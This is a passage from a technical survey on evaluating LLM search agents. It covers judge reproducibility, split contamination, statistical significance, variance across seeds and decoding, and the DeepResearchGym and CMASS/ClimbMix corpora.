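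### A judge that others can run again

Exact match is free and reproducible, which matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program has to score a very large number of attempts. But in the final test, it rejects too many correct answers and favours agents that have learned a dataset's style.

Reproducibility is a stronger argument than cost against using a judge at that stage. A company can change or withdraw a hosted judge, after which nobody can score a new agent under the old conditions. BrowseComp-Plus has already had to plan for this with GPT-4.1. Judging costs little compared with the agent's own run, which cost $95 with GPT-5. At the prices Pi-Serini lists for GPT-5.3-Codex, judging 830 answers would cost about $5 if each took 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

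An open-weight judge avoids the problem if everyone uses the same copy. Qwen3-32B is a reasonable choice for BrowseComp-Plus because it ranks the original agents almost exactly as GPT-4.1 does. The model's name doesn't fully specify the judge, so a paper should also give the version of the weights, their numerical precision, the software that runs the model, the sampling settings and whether the model reasons before giving its verdict. It should publish the complete prompt and the program that reads the verdict. Exact match on the extracted answer line is worth reporting as a second score, since a large change in only one of the scores can reveal a fault in the judge or the extraction.

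Teams should release the agent's full final response to every question, including the questions it failed to answer, along with the judge's verdicts. Extracted answers alone hide extraction errors and omit the stated confidence. Open release could leak the benchmark's answers onto the web, so teams could encrypt the responses. The benchmark appears to distribute its reference answers in encrypted form, since the Pi-Serini team stores them in a file marked "decrypted".

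If the responses are released, the benchmark's maintainers can also replace the judge, score every old run with the new one, and compare all the agents' scores directly again. Adding a fixed correction to the old scores would not work, because switching from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-32B lowers some runs by 0.1 points and raises another by 2.4.

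## Test splits, sample sizes and repeated runs

Two agents tested with the same corpus, retriever and scoring rule can still get different scores by chance. The gap depends partly on which questions are in the test set, random variation in the model's answers and, for a trained agent, random variation between training runs. Many gains in search-agent papers are only one or two points, which is often no larger than the differences these factors cause.

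### Development sets as test sets

The test answers for HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue are private, so only the datasets' maintainers can produce an official test score. Search-agent papers usually report scores on the development sets instead, whose answers are public. *SD-Search* (2026) calls the three "dev sets". Zhao and colleagues write of "test instances" from the same datasets, but these must also be development questions, since the team had the answers. The number of questions doesn't always identify the split, because HotpotQA's development set and its two test sets each have 7,405 questions. A team that downloads its questions from FlashRAG, as *GrepSeek* (2026) does, also adopts the toolkit's splits.

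The difference matters because teams use development sets to make choices. A training run saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different stages. If a team picks the checkpoint with the best development score and reports that score, part of the score is luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high. A rival team that reports only its last checkpoint doesn't get this increase.

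Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, avoid this problem by reporting the final checkpoint for all 13 of their training conditions, but they acknowledge that their seven benchmarks "informed development decisions", so some selection remains. A cleaner solution is to set aside some training questions for all such choices and use the development set once, at the end. HotpotQA has about 90,000 training questions, so this would still leave plenty for training.

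### Evidence shared between splits

Training and development questions can also share evidence and answers. Huang and colleagues generated questions from linked facts in Wikipedia, using 14,000 for training and 1,200 for development, and then checked the two sets for overlap. No question appears in both, but for 225 of the development questions (19%), all the labelled evidence also supports training questions, and for another 282 some of it does. The other 693 have entirely new evidence. About half of the development questions (606) share an answer entity with a training question.

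During training, an agent may learn a fact, or a query that finds the right passage, and later reuse it on a different question. A check for duplicate questions would miss this. In the same study, rewarding individual searches raised the average share of evidence found on the 1,200 questions from 27.5% to 32.0%. Scoring the 693 questions separately would show whether the improvement extends to new evidence.

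These percentages apply only to one synthetic dataset, whose two sets come from the same pool of facts and templates. The same audit would work on HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, because they also include evidence labels.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If an agent's accuracy is p on n questions, the standard error of its score is

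SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The score will usually fall within two standard errors of the accuracy on the whole pool. If two agents answer different samples of the same size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 times that of a single score.

If they answer the same questions, the comparison can be more precise, because a hard question tends to hurt both agents. Only the questions on which they disagree affect the gap. Let b be the number that only the first agent gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. Then

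gap = (b − c) / n

SE(gap) = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The table gives the approximate smallest gap, in percentage points, that would be statistically significant at the 5% level (1.96 standard errors). Accuracy is about 50% throughout.

| Questions | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant gap, different questions | Same questions, agents disagree on 25% | Same questions, agents disagree on 10% |
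| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.1 | 19.6 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| 125 (Bamboogle) | 4.5 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 830 (BrowseComp-Plus) | 1.7 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 3,197 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The 25% column uses a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared a very large number of model pairs. The variance of the difference between two models on a question is usually close to p(1 − p), which is 25% at this accuracy. Two versions of the same agent may disagree less often, but even then a two-point gain on BrowseComp-Plus falls just short of significance. A real gap of exactly the size in the table would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the gap has to be about 1.4 times as large.

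Li and colleagues report that, on BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions correctly only with shell tools and 76 only with the dense retriever. The gap is 12.0 points with a standard error of 1.9, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The paper's two accuracy figures are 11.0 points apart, which doesn't quite match these counts. Pairing lowers the standard error only slightly, from 2.1 to 1.9 points, because exactly one of the two set-ups was correct on 30% of the questions.

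Li and colleagues used only 50 questions from each of six older datasets, 300 in total. Their shell agent's 31-point lead over the best older agent is far too large to be due to chance. But ASearcher led Search-R1 by 5.6 points on the same 300 questions, and a lead would need to be about 8 points to be statistically significant in a test that doesn't pair the two agents' results by question.

Pi-Serini's 13-question lead over the released GPT-5 run with dense retrieval would be statistically significant only if the two runs differed in correctness on fewer than about 45 of the 830 questions. That is unlikely because the runs used different retrievers and tools.

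The formula works only for right-or-wrong scores. For token F1 or an average over several attempts, a team can use a paired bootstrap, as *RRSI* (2026) does. The bootstrap samples tasks from the original set with replacement, recalculates the gap between the two systems, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval.

### What averaging four samples removes

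Language models normally choose each word partly at random, a process called decoding, so the same agent can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Wang separates this variation from the variation between questions. With a term added for training, the variance of one trained agent's score is approximately

Var(score) = V_training + V_questions / N + V_decoding / (N × K)

where N is the number of questions and K the number of attempts at each. Averaging four attempts divides the decoding term by four, which halves its contribution to the standard error. It does nothing about the choice of questions, and it can't show whether a second training run would have produced a better or worse agent.

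Removing decoding variation can still make a paired comparison much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant gap is 11 points without pairing or averaging repeated runs, 8 points with either one, and between 2 and 4 points with both. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so most of the noise left after pairing comes from decoding.

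Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, but setting it to zero doesn't eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at problems from one benchmark. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Attempts often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences led to different strategies.

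Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran search agents twice on the same questions in *RE-Searcher*. They report that with Qwen2.5, about as many questions were answered correctly in only one run as in both, while GPT-4o was much more consistent. However, the text defines the unstable group as questions answered correctly in exactly one run, while the figure's caption defines it as those answered correctly in at least one. Under the caption's definition, the unstable group would include every question answered correctly in both runs, so the Qwen2.5 result would mean that few questions were answered correctly in only one.

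### Training seeds

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the questions. Several papers have repeated training with different seeds. SD-Search used five seeds and reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on the large single-hop sets, 0.9 to 1.5 on HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue, and 2.2 to 2.8 on Bamboogle. *DAGent* (2026) used three seeds and reports standard deviations below 1.6 points for its agents on three harder benchmarks, including BrowseComp-Plus.

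*Search-E1* (2026) offers a good test of a small published gain. Its method averages 44.0 on exact match over the usual seven question sets, compared with 42.6 for ordinary GRPO training. Each figure is a mean over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7. The standard error of the 1.4-point gain is

√(0.6² / 3 + 0.7² / 3) = 0.53

With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.9 points. The gain is probably real, since it appears on all seven test sets, but it narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. On Bamboogle, the gain is a single question. If each method had been trained only once, the worse method would have had roughly a 6% chance of scoring higher.

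The evidence is stronger for SD-Search's 2.4-point gain over AutoRefine, another RL method. With five seeds for each method, the same calculation gives an interval of about 1.2 to 3.6 points. Both intervals assume that new training runs are tested on the same questions, and would be wider if the questions were new too.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a useful approximation for planning such experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, each method needs about

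16 × sd² / gap²

runs, where sd is the standard deviation between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.7, a 1.4-point gain needs four training runs per method and a 1-point gain needs eight. With the 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents, a 1-point gain needs 36 runs.

In the four-method comparison by Zhao and colleagues, Search-R1 leads IGPO by less than half a point in the main setting. Averaging four attempts per question keeps decoding noise small, but if training seeds affect scores as much there as in Search-E1, a second training run could easily reverse the order. Wan and colleagues cover more of the variation, with four attempts per question and three independent runs for most experiments, but use at most 125 questions per benchmark.

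Part of the variation between trained agents is really decoding noise in their test scores. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which studies programs that improve agents automatically, shows how to remove it. The method tests each of several independently produced agents M times and calculates

V_training = variance of the agents' mean scores − V_repeat / M

where V_repeat is the variance between repeated tests of the same agent. If the result is negative, the agents differ no more than repeated tests of a single agent would.

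The main source of variation differs between experiments. A second run of RRSI's automatic search for a better harness changed the final scores by at most 1.8 points, less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested one unchanged agent four times on BrowseComp, and the scores had a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Decoding alone could produce that much variation only on a very small set of questions, so changes in web results may have contributed.

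### Ten runs of a deployed system

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) studied where repeated runs diverge by putting 739 questions about software products to a deployed search agent ten times each. The model, tools, documents and decoding settings stayed the same across runs. Each question has one documentation page labelled as its source, and a run counts as a hit if it retrieves that page.

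The average run found the right page for 61.5% of the questions. At least one of the ten runs found it for 69.4%, but all ten found it for only 50.9%. So for 18.5% of the questions, or about 137, some runs found the page and others did not.

The overall score varies much less between runs than the results on individual questions do, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. If the questions vary independently, these figures imply that the hit rate has a standard deviation of at most about 0.8 points between runs. A single run is therefore enough to estimate the average, but not to predict whether the agent will find the same page in another run.

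To locate the differences, Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of runs on the same question. A language model set aside pairs whose answers were equivalent, which left 8,092 of about 33,000. The team then classified each remaining pair by the first step at which the two runs acted differently:

| First difference | Share of differing pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Searches (number, tool or wording) | 43.9% |
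| Final answer only | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common single difference, at 20.1% of pairs, was the number of searches the agent sent at once in the first round. For one question about usage reports, one run sent four searches and the other sent three. In 185 pairs, the runs followed the same steps but gave contradictory answers. In one of these pairs, one answer said that a certain type of test environment could be reset, and the other said it could not.

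The first difference between two runs is not necessarily the cause of their different answers. For example, they may send different numbers of searches, find the same page and then read it differently. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of searches would test this, but Gupta and colleagues leave that to future work. The shares also depend on the similarity thresholds they chose for counting two queries or lines of reasoning as different.

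### Separating the corpus from chance

Measuring the effect of a new corpus also requires repeated runs. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) compared answers from one part of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with answers from three and seven parts. Each larger corpus contained the smaller one. The system searched once per question through a public search service and gave the top eight documents to a model, so it was simpler than a search agent.

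The main study used 400 questions from Natural Questions. Ning and Li excluded 2,400 questions used in earlier development work, then chose the 400 from the rest with a hash function. They preregistered the questions, the procedure and the criteria for a positive result. The model answered every question twice with each corpus. A language model judged which answers meant the same thing, without seeing the reference answers or which corpus each answer came from.

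Between the smallest and largest corpus, 21.1% of answer pairs differed in meaning. But 10.9% also differed when the corpus stayed the same. The effect of the corpus is the difference:

excess churn = 21.125 − 10.875 = 10.25 points

The 95% confidence interval is 7.2 to 13.4 points. Comparing one answer from each corpus would have made the effect look twice as large. When answers are compared by exact wording instead of meaning, the excess is 6.44 points, because 75% of repeated answers already differ in wording.

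Exact-match accuracy fell by 1.5 points over the same change in corpus. Of 800 pairs of answers, 46 went from matching the reference to not matching it and 34 went the other way, a difference well within chance. Most of the changes in the answers came from 40 questions on which the model gave one answer both times with the small corpus and a different answer both times with the large one. For example, it twice named Darth Vader's Star Destroyer as the *Devastator* with the small corpus and twice as the *Executor* with the large one. For 35 of the 40 questions, none of the answers matched the reference, so the change did not affect the exact-match score.

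A second preregistered study, with 200 TriviaQA questions, found a smaller excess of 2.1 points while accuracy rose by 1.25. Both studies added the same documents in the same order, so they don't show how much churn a different expansion would cause. The effect on a search agent could be larger, because a changed result can lead to a different next query, or smaller, because the agent can recover later. Each repeat in the agent's baseline would also have to include the whole search, because an agent's searches vary, whereas Ning and Li's system retrieved the same documents on both attempts.

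### What repetition costs

Repeating a test of a strong agent is expensive. One run of BrowseComp-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Li and colleagues $1,440 with the dense retriever and $1,016 with shell tools. Four runs of each would cost almost $10,000 in total. Repeating training is slow. Huang and colleagues needed about 30 hours on two A100 GPUs for each condition, so running two more seeds for all 13 conditions would take about a month on the same GPUs.

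A team should normally add unused questions, if there are any, before it repeats questions. Suppose the per-question difference between two agents' scores has a variance of 0.1 from questions and 0.2 from decoding. Four attempts at each of 1,000 questions give a standard error of 1.2 points, while one attempt at each of 4,000 gives 0.9 with about the same compute. Zhao and colleagues could have added questions on HotpotQA, where they used at most 1,000 of the 7,405 development questions. Repeats make more sense for Bamboogle and BrowseComp-Plus, which have no more questions to add, or when the study is about reliability.

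Publishing the list of question identifiers takes very little effort and lets later teams make paired comparisons. Zheng et al. released a sample of 3,197 questions, with 512 from each of six datasets and all 125 from Bamboogle, which Huang et al. and Fu et al. reused. However, teams that keep testing on a shared list will gradually adapt their methods to it. Ning and Li released identifiers without the question text, which avoids spreading the questions further.

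A fixed seed helps reproduce a random sample of questions or the order of training data. Wang calls it brittle for decoding because it works only with exactly the same model. Fixing the seed also makes a lucky score repeatable, but no more accurate.

Released trajectories, the full records of each attempt, are the best substitute for paying for another run. Anyone can use them to count the questions on which two agents disagree, calculate a paired standard error, or find the step where the agents diverged. Released weights, such as those from Zhao and colleagues, are more useful because others can test them on new questions. Neither shows what another training seed would have produced. With only one training run per method, a team can still show that one trained agent beats another, but it has much weaker evidence that its training method is better.

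## Large shared corpora: DeepResearchGym and CMASS

Wiki-fixed and BrowseComp-Plus both contain documents added because they support the test questions. Repeated runs can't correct for this selection, because every run searches the same documents. Two projects instead use web text that others collected for different purposes. DeepResearchGym is a search service over archived web pages, and CMASS is a set of 423 questions with evidence that its developers found in a corpus for training language models.

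### A free search service over archived pages

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers free search over two English-language archives. ClueWeb22-B has about 87 million popular pages from 2022, which a commercial search engine rated as likely to satisfy its users. The other, a FineWeb snapshot from December 2024, has more than 180 million pages. A search request returns a ranked list, and a fetch request returns the archived text of a page. Anyone who later checks an agent's citations can therefore read the same text the agent read, even if the live page has changed.

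The encoder, MiniCPM-Embedding-Light, reads up to 8,192 tokens of each page and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers. The service uses DiskANN, an approximate index that links each vector to some of its neighbours in advance. A search follows these links towards the query and keeps a list of the L best candidates found so far. The developers split each archive into parts of at most 25 million pages, search the parts in parallel and merge the results.

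A longer candidate list makes the search more accurate but slower. In a test with 100 results per search, raising L, the length of that list, from 100 to 500 increased the share of the true top ten that the index found from 90.0% to 95.4%. Ranking quality barely changed, from 39.40 to 39.55 on nDCG@10, a measure that gives more credit for relevant pages near the top, so the approximation seems to do little harm. But the service sets L to five times the number of results requested, so an agent that asks for ten gets an L of only 50. That is below every value tested, so the index probably misses at least a tenth of the true top ten.

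The same query should always return the same ranking because the pages, encoder and index are fixed. This is inferred from the design, not from a test that repeats old queries months later. The operator of a hosted service can rebuild an index or change a default, so users should save the document identifiers from every search.

It is unclear whether the hosted service still runs in late 2026. Most of its developers and its contact address are at Carnegie Mellon University. The developers released the code for running the search system locally, so others can rebuild it if the service closes. Rebuilding it with ClueWeb22 requires a research licence, but FineWeb is open to everyone.

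### The same systems with commercial search

DeepResearchGym scores long reports instead of short answers. Its test uses 1,000 questions from Researchy Questions, a collection of complex queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. For each question, a language model extracts the main points from the pages that searchers clicked. The main metric, key point recall, is the share of these points that a report covers:

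KPR = (1/M) Σ_j c_j

M is the number of key points, and c_j is 1 if the report supports point j and 0 otherwise. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also checks for contradictions and rates clarity and insight. It compares each cited claim with its source and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Citation precision is the average of these scores.

Ning and colleagues ran five systems with their usual commercial search service and again with DeepResearchGym:

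| System | Key point recall, commercial | Key point recall, DeepResearchGym | Citation precision, commercial | Citation precision, DeepResearchGym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 | 85.9 | 81.3 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

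The paper concludes that the ranking of systems is stable across search services. This is true of the large gaps, such as GPT-Researcher's lead and the low scores of Search-R1, which writes short answers. But OpenDeepSearch and HuggingFace DeepSearch tied when using commercial search and were almost 8 points apart when using DeepResearchGym, so the choice of search service can change the order of systems this close.

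The higher key point recall doesn't show that DeepResearchGym searches better than the commercial services. The key points come from pages in ClueWeb22, which the experiment also searched, so the agents could find those same pages. Running the systems on FineWeb would remove much of this advantage.

Scores on individual questions are less stable than the averages. Key point recall correlates moderately to strongly between the two search services for the better systems, but citation quality hardly correlates. A team could therefore use DeepResearchGym to compare average performance, but not to predict which questions a system will handle badly on the live web.

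Seven people, all co-authors, also compared pairs of reports for 210 questions. Their agreement with each other was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between their judgments and the automatic metrics was 0.84 to 0.89, except for key point recall, the main metric, where it was 0.72. This may be because a report can cover many points and still read badly.

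### Finding out whether a corpus can answer the questions

DeepResearchGym does not check whether its archives contain the answer to a question. This matters less for open-ended reports than for questions with one correct answer. NVIDIA describes an experiment from OpenResearcher, a project that generates training examples for search agents. With gpt-oss-120B as the agent, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 56.0% when the corpus held only the supporting passages, 31.2% when it also held 15 million FineWeb documents, and 0.71% when it held only the FineWeb documents. Moving hard questions to an independent corpus without checking that it contains the answers would therefore produce a test that almost no agent could pass.

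CMASS solves this by projection: it keeps an existing question and looks for its evidence in a different corpus. Its corpus is ClimbMix, a set of 553 million documents (about 400 billion tokens) that NVIDIA released for training language models. NVIDIA grouped web text by topic, removed low-quality groups and searched for a mixture that worked well for training. ClimbMix is independent of any benchmark, but it is not a random sample of the web, because the filters removed some of the advertising and other poor pages that a real search engine has to rank below the good ones.

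ClimbMix is a practical size for a university group, at least with BM25, whose index takes 559 GB. Dense retrieval would take about 2.3 TB even with one vector per document, assuming vectors like DeepResearchGym's stored as four-byte numbers. The documents are short, with a median of 614 tokens, so an agent can usually read a whole document instead of the truncated text it would get in BrowseComp-Plus.

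### Projection with one question

One BrowseComp-Plus question concerns a volunteer group that located and dated a very old lost bridge near its village between 2016 and 2023. The village takes its name from a river and a walking stick, and the question asks for its by-name. The answer is "Little Lovely", an old name for Ancrum in Scotland. Projection works as follows:

1. An agent splits the question into hops, each of which is a single fact. A heritage society found and dated the bridge near Ancrum in 2018. The bridge dates from the mid-1300s. Ancrum's name comes from the river Alne and a word for a walking stick. Its by-name is "Little Lovely".
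2. The agent searches ClimbMix with BM25 for documents that state each fact. Three documents cover all four facts here. A script checks that every quotation occurs in the document that the agent cites.
3. An auditing agent lists the question's conditions again from its wording and checks the evidence for each. A matching name is not enough, because the document must also support the right date, place and relationship.
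4. Another agent searches for rival answers, such as a second village that fits all the clues. It can use the live web for ideas, but only ClimbMix documents count as evidence. A separate agent decides whether a rival is valid. The question gets one repair after a valid objection, and a second valid objection excludes it.
5. One of the authors reads the question, the quotations and the findings about rivals, then accepts the question, asks for changes or rejects it. Except for HotpotQA questions, another agent then rereads the evidence.
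6. To produce relevance judgments, an agent writes four to eight queries for each fact, and language models judge the most promising results. The team then adds relevant documents that the tested agents found, along with duplicates that contain the same evidence.

The Ancrum question comes from the first release, in August 2026. *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes that release, which had simpler checks. The fuller process above is from CMASS v1.0, released in October.

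A failed projection shows which facts are missing. Another question asks for a poet whose recorded poems ended up in a dry well after her death. ClimbMix has documents on the poet, Arnimal, and on her husband, but the agent found none that mentioned the well or placed her birth between 1720 and 1764, so the team dropped the question.

The October version allows limited edits. The team corrected a BrowseComp-Plus clue that gave a former prime minister of Vanuatu the title "head of state". A HotpotQA question asked which award the physicist Isidor Rabi won. He won several, so the team added a range of years that only the Nobel Prize fits. They excluded a question on how often Margaret Atwood had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize because the stored answer predates her 2019 shortlisting. These checks also catch some of the outdated answers that affect Wiki-18.

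### GPT-6.1 Sol with and without search

CMASS v1.0 draws on BrowseComp-Plus, HotpotQA, DeepSearchQA and Total Recall QA (TRQA), which asks for counts and other totals over a set of items. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested three models with BM25, five results per search and a tool that returns the first 200 lines of a document. They also ran a supplied-evidence test, like the one on BrowseComp-Plus, on the questions GPT-6.1 Sol had missed.

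| Source of questions | Questions | Accuracy with search | Closed-book accuracy | Missed with search | Corrected with supplied evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 80 | 85.0% | 52.5% | 12 | 12 |
| TRQA | 68 | 94.1% | – | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSearchQA | 71 | 90.1% | 70.4% | 7 | 6 |
| HotpotQA | 204 | 94.6% | 89.7% | 11 | 10 |

HotpotQA is now a poor test of search for a model as strong as GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered 183 of the 204 questions from memory or by inference. Search could correct the answers to only the other 21. An agent using this model could therefore score about 90% even if its searches returned nothing useful, and perfect search would add at most 10.3 points. A two-point difference between two agents using the model would be about four questions.

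HotpotQA can still be useful for testing the small models in much of the academic work. Without search, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 18 to 19 on exact match in the Search-R1 and ReSearch papers, which left room for improvement on most questions. Those scores are not directly comparable with the 89.7%, which comes from a selected set of questions and an LLM judge, but the gap is large enough to show that how useful an old question set is depends on the model.

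The BrowseComp-Plus questions remain more informative, since search adds at least 26 correct answers out of 80. But GPT-6.1 Sol answers just over half of them without searching, compared with 26.2% for GPT-5 on the full benchmark in 2025. Some of the rise may come from selecting questions whose facts appear in ClimbMix, because those facts are probably better known. Closed-book accuracy also doesn't show whether a model saw the benchmark in training or learned the facts elsewhere.

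Search ability still matters for weaker models. On the same 80 questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 27.5% with search and Qwen 3.5 9B scores 16.3%. Each model's searches cover 31.4% of the hops, compared with 75.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Because Gemma and Qwen have equal coverage, Gemma's nine-question lead must come from something else, such as better reasoning or prior knowledge.

When given the evidence, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered 32 of the 34 questions it had failed, which suggests that better searching could fix most of its failures. However, it might also have answered some of them correctly on a second ordinary attempt, since answers vary between runs. Repeating the 34 questions with search would show how many. It is also unclear from this result whether the model missed a document the first time or found it and misread it.

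GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every answer, including its own. Vuong and colleagues avoided self-grading in CORE by using a judge, GPT-5.5, that was not one of the agents they tested. Rescoring the CMASS answers with another judge would show whether self-grading affects GPT-6.1 Sol's lead.

### Documents found and facts found

The August release directly compares a small corpus with a large one. The strongest agent answered 86.0% of the 57 questions with the BrowseComp-Plus corpus and 80.7% with the larger ClimbMix. The difference is three questions, which could easily be chance. With ClimbMix, the agent's evidence recall fell much further, from 84.3% to 21.4%, and it made 63% more searches.

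Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues conclude that ClimbMix makes retrieval the hard part. The extra searches support this, but the two recall figures are not comparable because the test sets differ in how many documents they count per question. BrowseComp-Plus has about six evidence documents per question. The August release has 6,695 relevance judgments for 57 questions, or about 117 each, because many ClimbMix documents state the same fact. An agent that found one good document for every fact and then stopped would have very low recall on the August release.

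The October version therefore adds hop groundedness, the share of a question's facts that at least one retrieved document supports. On HotpotQA, GPT-6.1 Sol found only 17.2% of the relevant documents but covered 90.2% of the facts. Hop groundedness is a much better measure for a corpus in which about 40% of documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate.

An agent can sometimes answer a question correctly without high coverage of the facts. For example, one document gives both the origin of Ancrum's name and its by-name, so an agent could answer that question without learning about the bridge. High coverage also does not guarantee a right answer. On TRQA, both open-weight models covered more of the facts than GPT-6.1 Sol but answered fewer questions correctly.

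### Selection, pooling and single runs

CMASS includes only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and many of those have changed. According to the paper, GPT-6.1 Sol's closed-book accuracy is higher than the share of unchanged questions on every dataset. The model answered 42 of the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly without searching, so at most 41 kept their original wording and answer. Scores on this set shouldn't be treated as BrowseComp-Plus scores.

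The selection may also favour BM25, because the projection agents searched with it. A question could be rejected because BM25 missed evidence that is in ClimbMix, so the remaining questions are ones for which BM25 can find the evidence. A test of BM25 against a dense retriever on CMASS would therefore be biased towards BM25, although a comparison of two agents that both use BM25 would not. Projecting a sample of the rejected questions again with a dense retriever would show how serious the bias is.

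Pooling creates another bias. The three tested agents retrieved 41,312 question-document pairs that nobody had judged. Judging them all would have been expensive, so the team judged only the 4,403 that matched certain keywords and kept 3,102 as relevant. The scoring treats the rest as irrelevant, including any that state a relevant fact in words the keywords didn't match.

A new agent is at a disadvantage here because nobody has judged the documents that only it finds. Documents that only Qwen retrieved account for 1,353 of the 40,736 final judgments, or about 3%. This share is small, but it matters when even GPT-6.1 Sol finds only 17.2% of the relevant HotpotQA documents. Removing Qwen's unique documents and rescoring Qwen as if it were new would give an estimate of the bias. Pooling does not affect answer accuracy, which should remain the main score for new systems.

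Each model attempted each question once per condition. The 32.5-point effect of search on the BrowseComp-Plus questions is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between agents would be hard to establish. If two agents disagree on 10% of the 80 questions, the gap between their scores must be about 7 points to be statistically significant. Combining the four question sets would give more statistical power, but the combined score would mostly reflect HotpotQA, which supplies almost half of the questions.

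### TREC and CORE

The Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) track at TREC adopted ClimbMix as its official corpus in 2026, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report that 30 teams took part. The track previously used MS MARCO V2.1, which has 10,960,555 documents according to the TREC RAG Track's *TREC 2025 RAG Corpus*. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes an evaluation of relevance, completeness and support for citations on long, multi-sentence queries. If the new edition produces similar judgments for ClimbMix, researchers will have a second set of questions for it.

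This adoption is not fully independent evidence of demand, because Jimmy Lin of the University of Waterloo is both a listed organiser of the 2025 TREC RAG Track and a co-author of CMASS. CORE is more independent evidence because its authors work at Qualcomm.

Vuong and colleagues built a dense index over ClimbMix and tested three models in three harnesses on the 57 questions from August:

| Model | Tongyi DeepResearch harness | OpenResearcher harness | CORE harness |
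| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9 | 56.1 | 68.4 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B | 24.6 | 31.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33.3 | 22.8 | 35.1 |

CORE leads with every model, but only by one question with Qwen3.8-27B. That model also scores six questions higher in the Tongyi harness than in OpenResearcher's, whereas on BrowseComp-Plus it scored slightly lower in the Tongyi harness. The larger corpus may have caused this reversal, or it may be due to chance, since there are only 57 questions. Running the same systems on all 423 questions of CMASS v1.0 would be a stronger test.

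### Keeping a shared corpus usable

CORE appeared in November, after CMASS v1.0, but used the August release. It reports the number of questions and judgments, so readers can identify the version. The version matters because at most 41 of the original BrowseComp-Plus questions remain unchanged in v1.0, so at least 16 of the 57 August questions must have been edited or dropped. The CMASS paper includes a dated list of changes and a request that users state which version they tested.

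CMASS distributes questions and document identifiers but not the ClimbMix corpus, so it depends on NVIDIA or someone else continuing to host the files. Each identifier records a document's original file and row, so a reordered copy would no longer match the judgments unless it kept the old identifiers. With MS MARCO V2.1, TREC published a checksum, a short code that lets users confirm they have exactly the same file. A checksum for ClimbMix would be just as useful.

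Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues publish which documents are relevant to each question but withhold the hops and the documents that support each hop. Researchers can send in their search logs and receive scores for hop groundedness. Withholding these labels makes it harder to train an agent on the reasoning steps, though agents can still be trained on the questions and answers, which are public. If the team stops scoring logs, nobody else can calculate this metric. Depositing the labels with a second institution would reduce that risk.

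Software can prevent other mistakes, such as using the wrong version of a test set's relevance judgments. Lin (2026), in *Reproducibility in the Era of AI Agents*, points out that TREC-COVID, a set of medical search queries, has at least a dozen versions of its judgments. Lin's toolkit, Anserini, lists its ready-made indexes and question sets by name, downloads the right files and provides expected scores for comparison. Lin argues that AI agents will increasingly rerun experiments, so the software should have simple commands and clear instructions for checking the results. An expected BM25 score for CMASS would let a new team detect a wrong index before paying for a full agent run.

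A related problem is that papers often test on different parts of a benchmark and average the results differently. *SuiteEval* (Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2026) addresses this by running every dataset in a chosen collection with the same metrics and averaging rule. It also deletes each index once the tests that need it are finished, which cut disk use from about 22.9 GB to 4.9 GB in one BM25 experiment. SuiteEval tests retrievers, not agents, but the same approach would suit CMASS. A program that always ran all four question sets with their closed-book controls would stop a paper from reporting only the set on which its agent did best.
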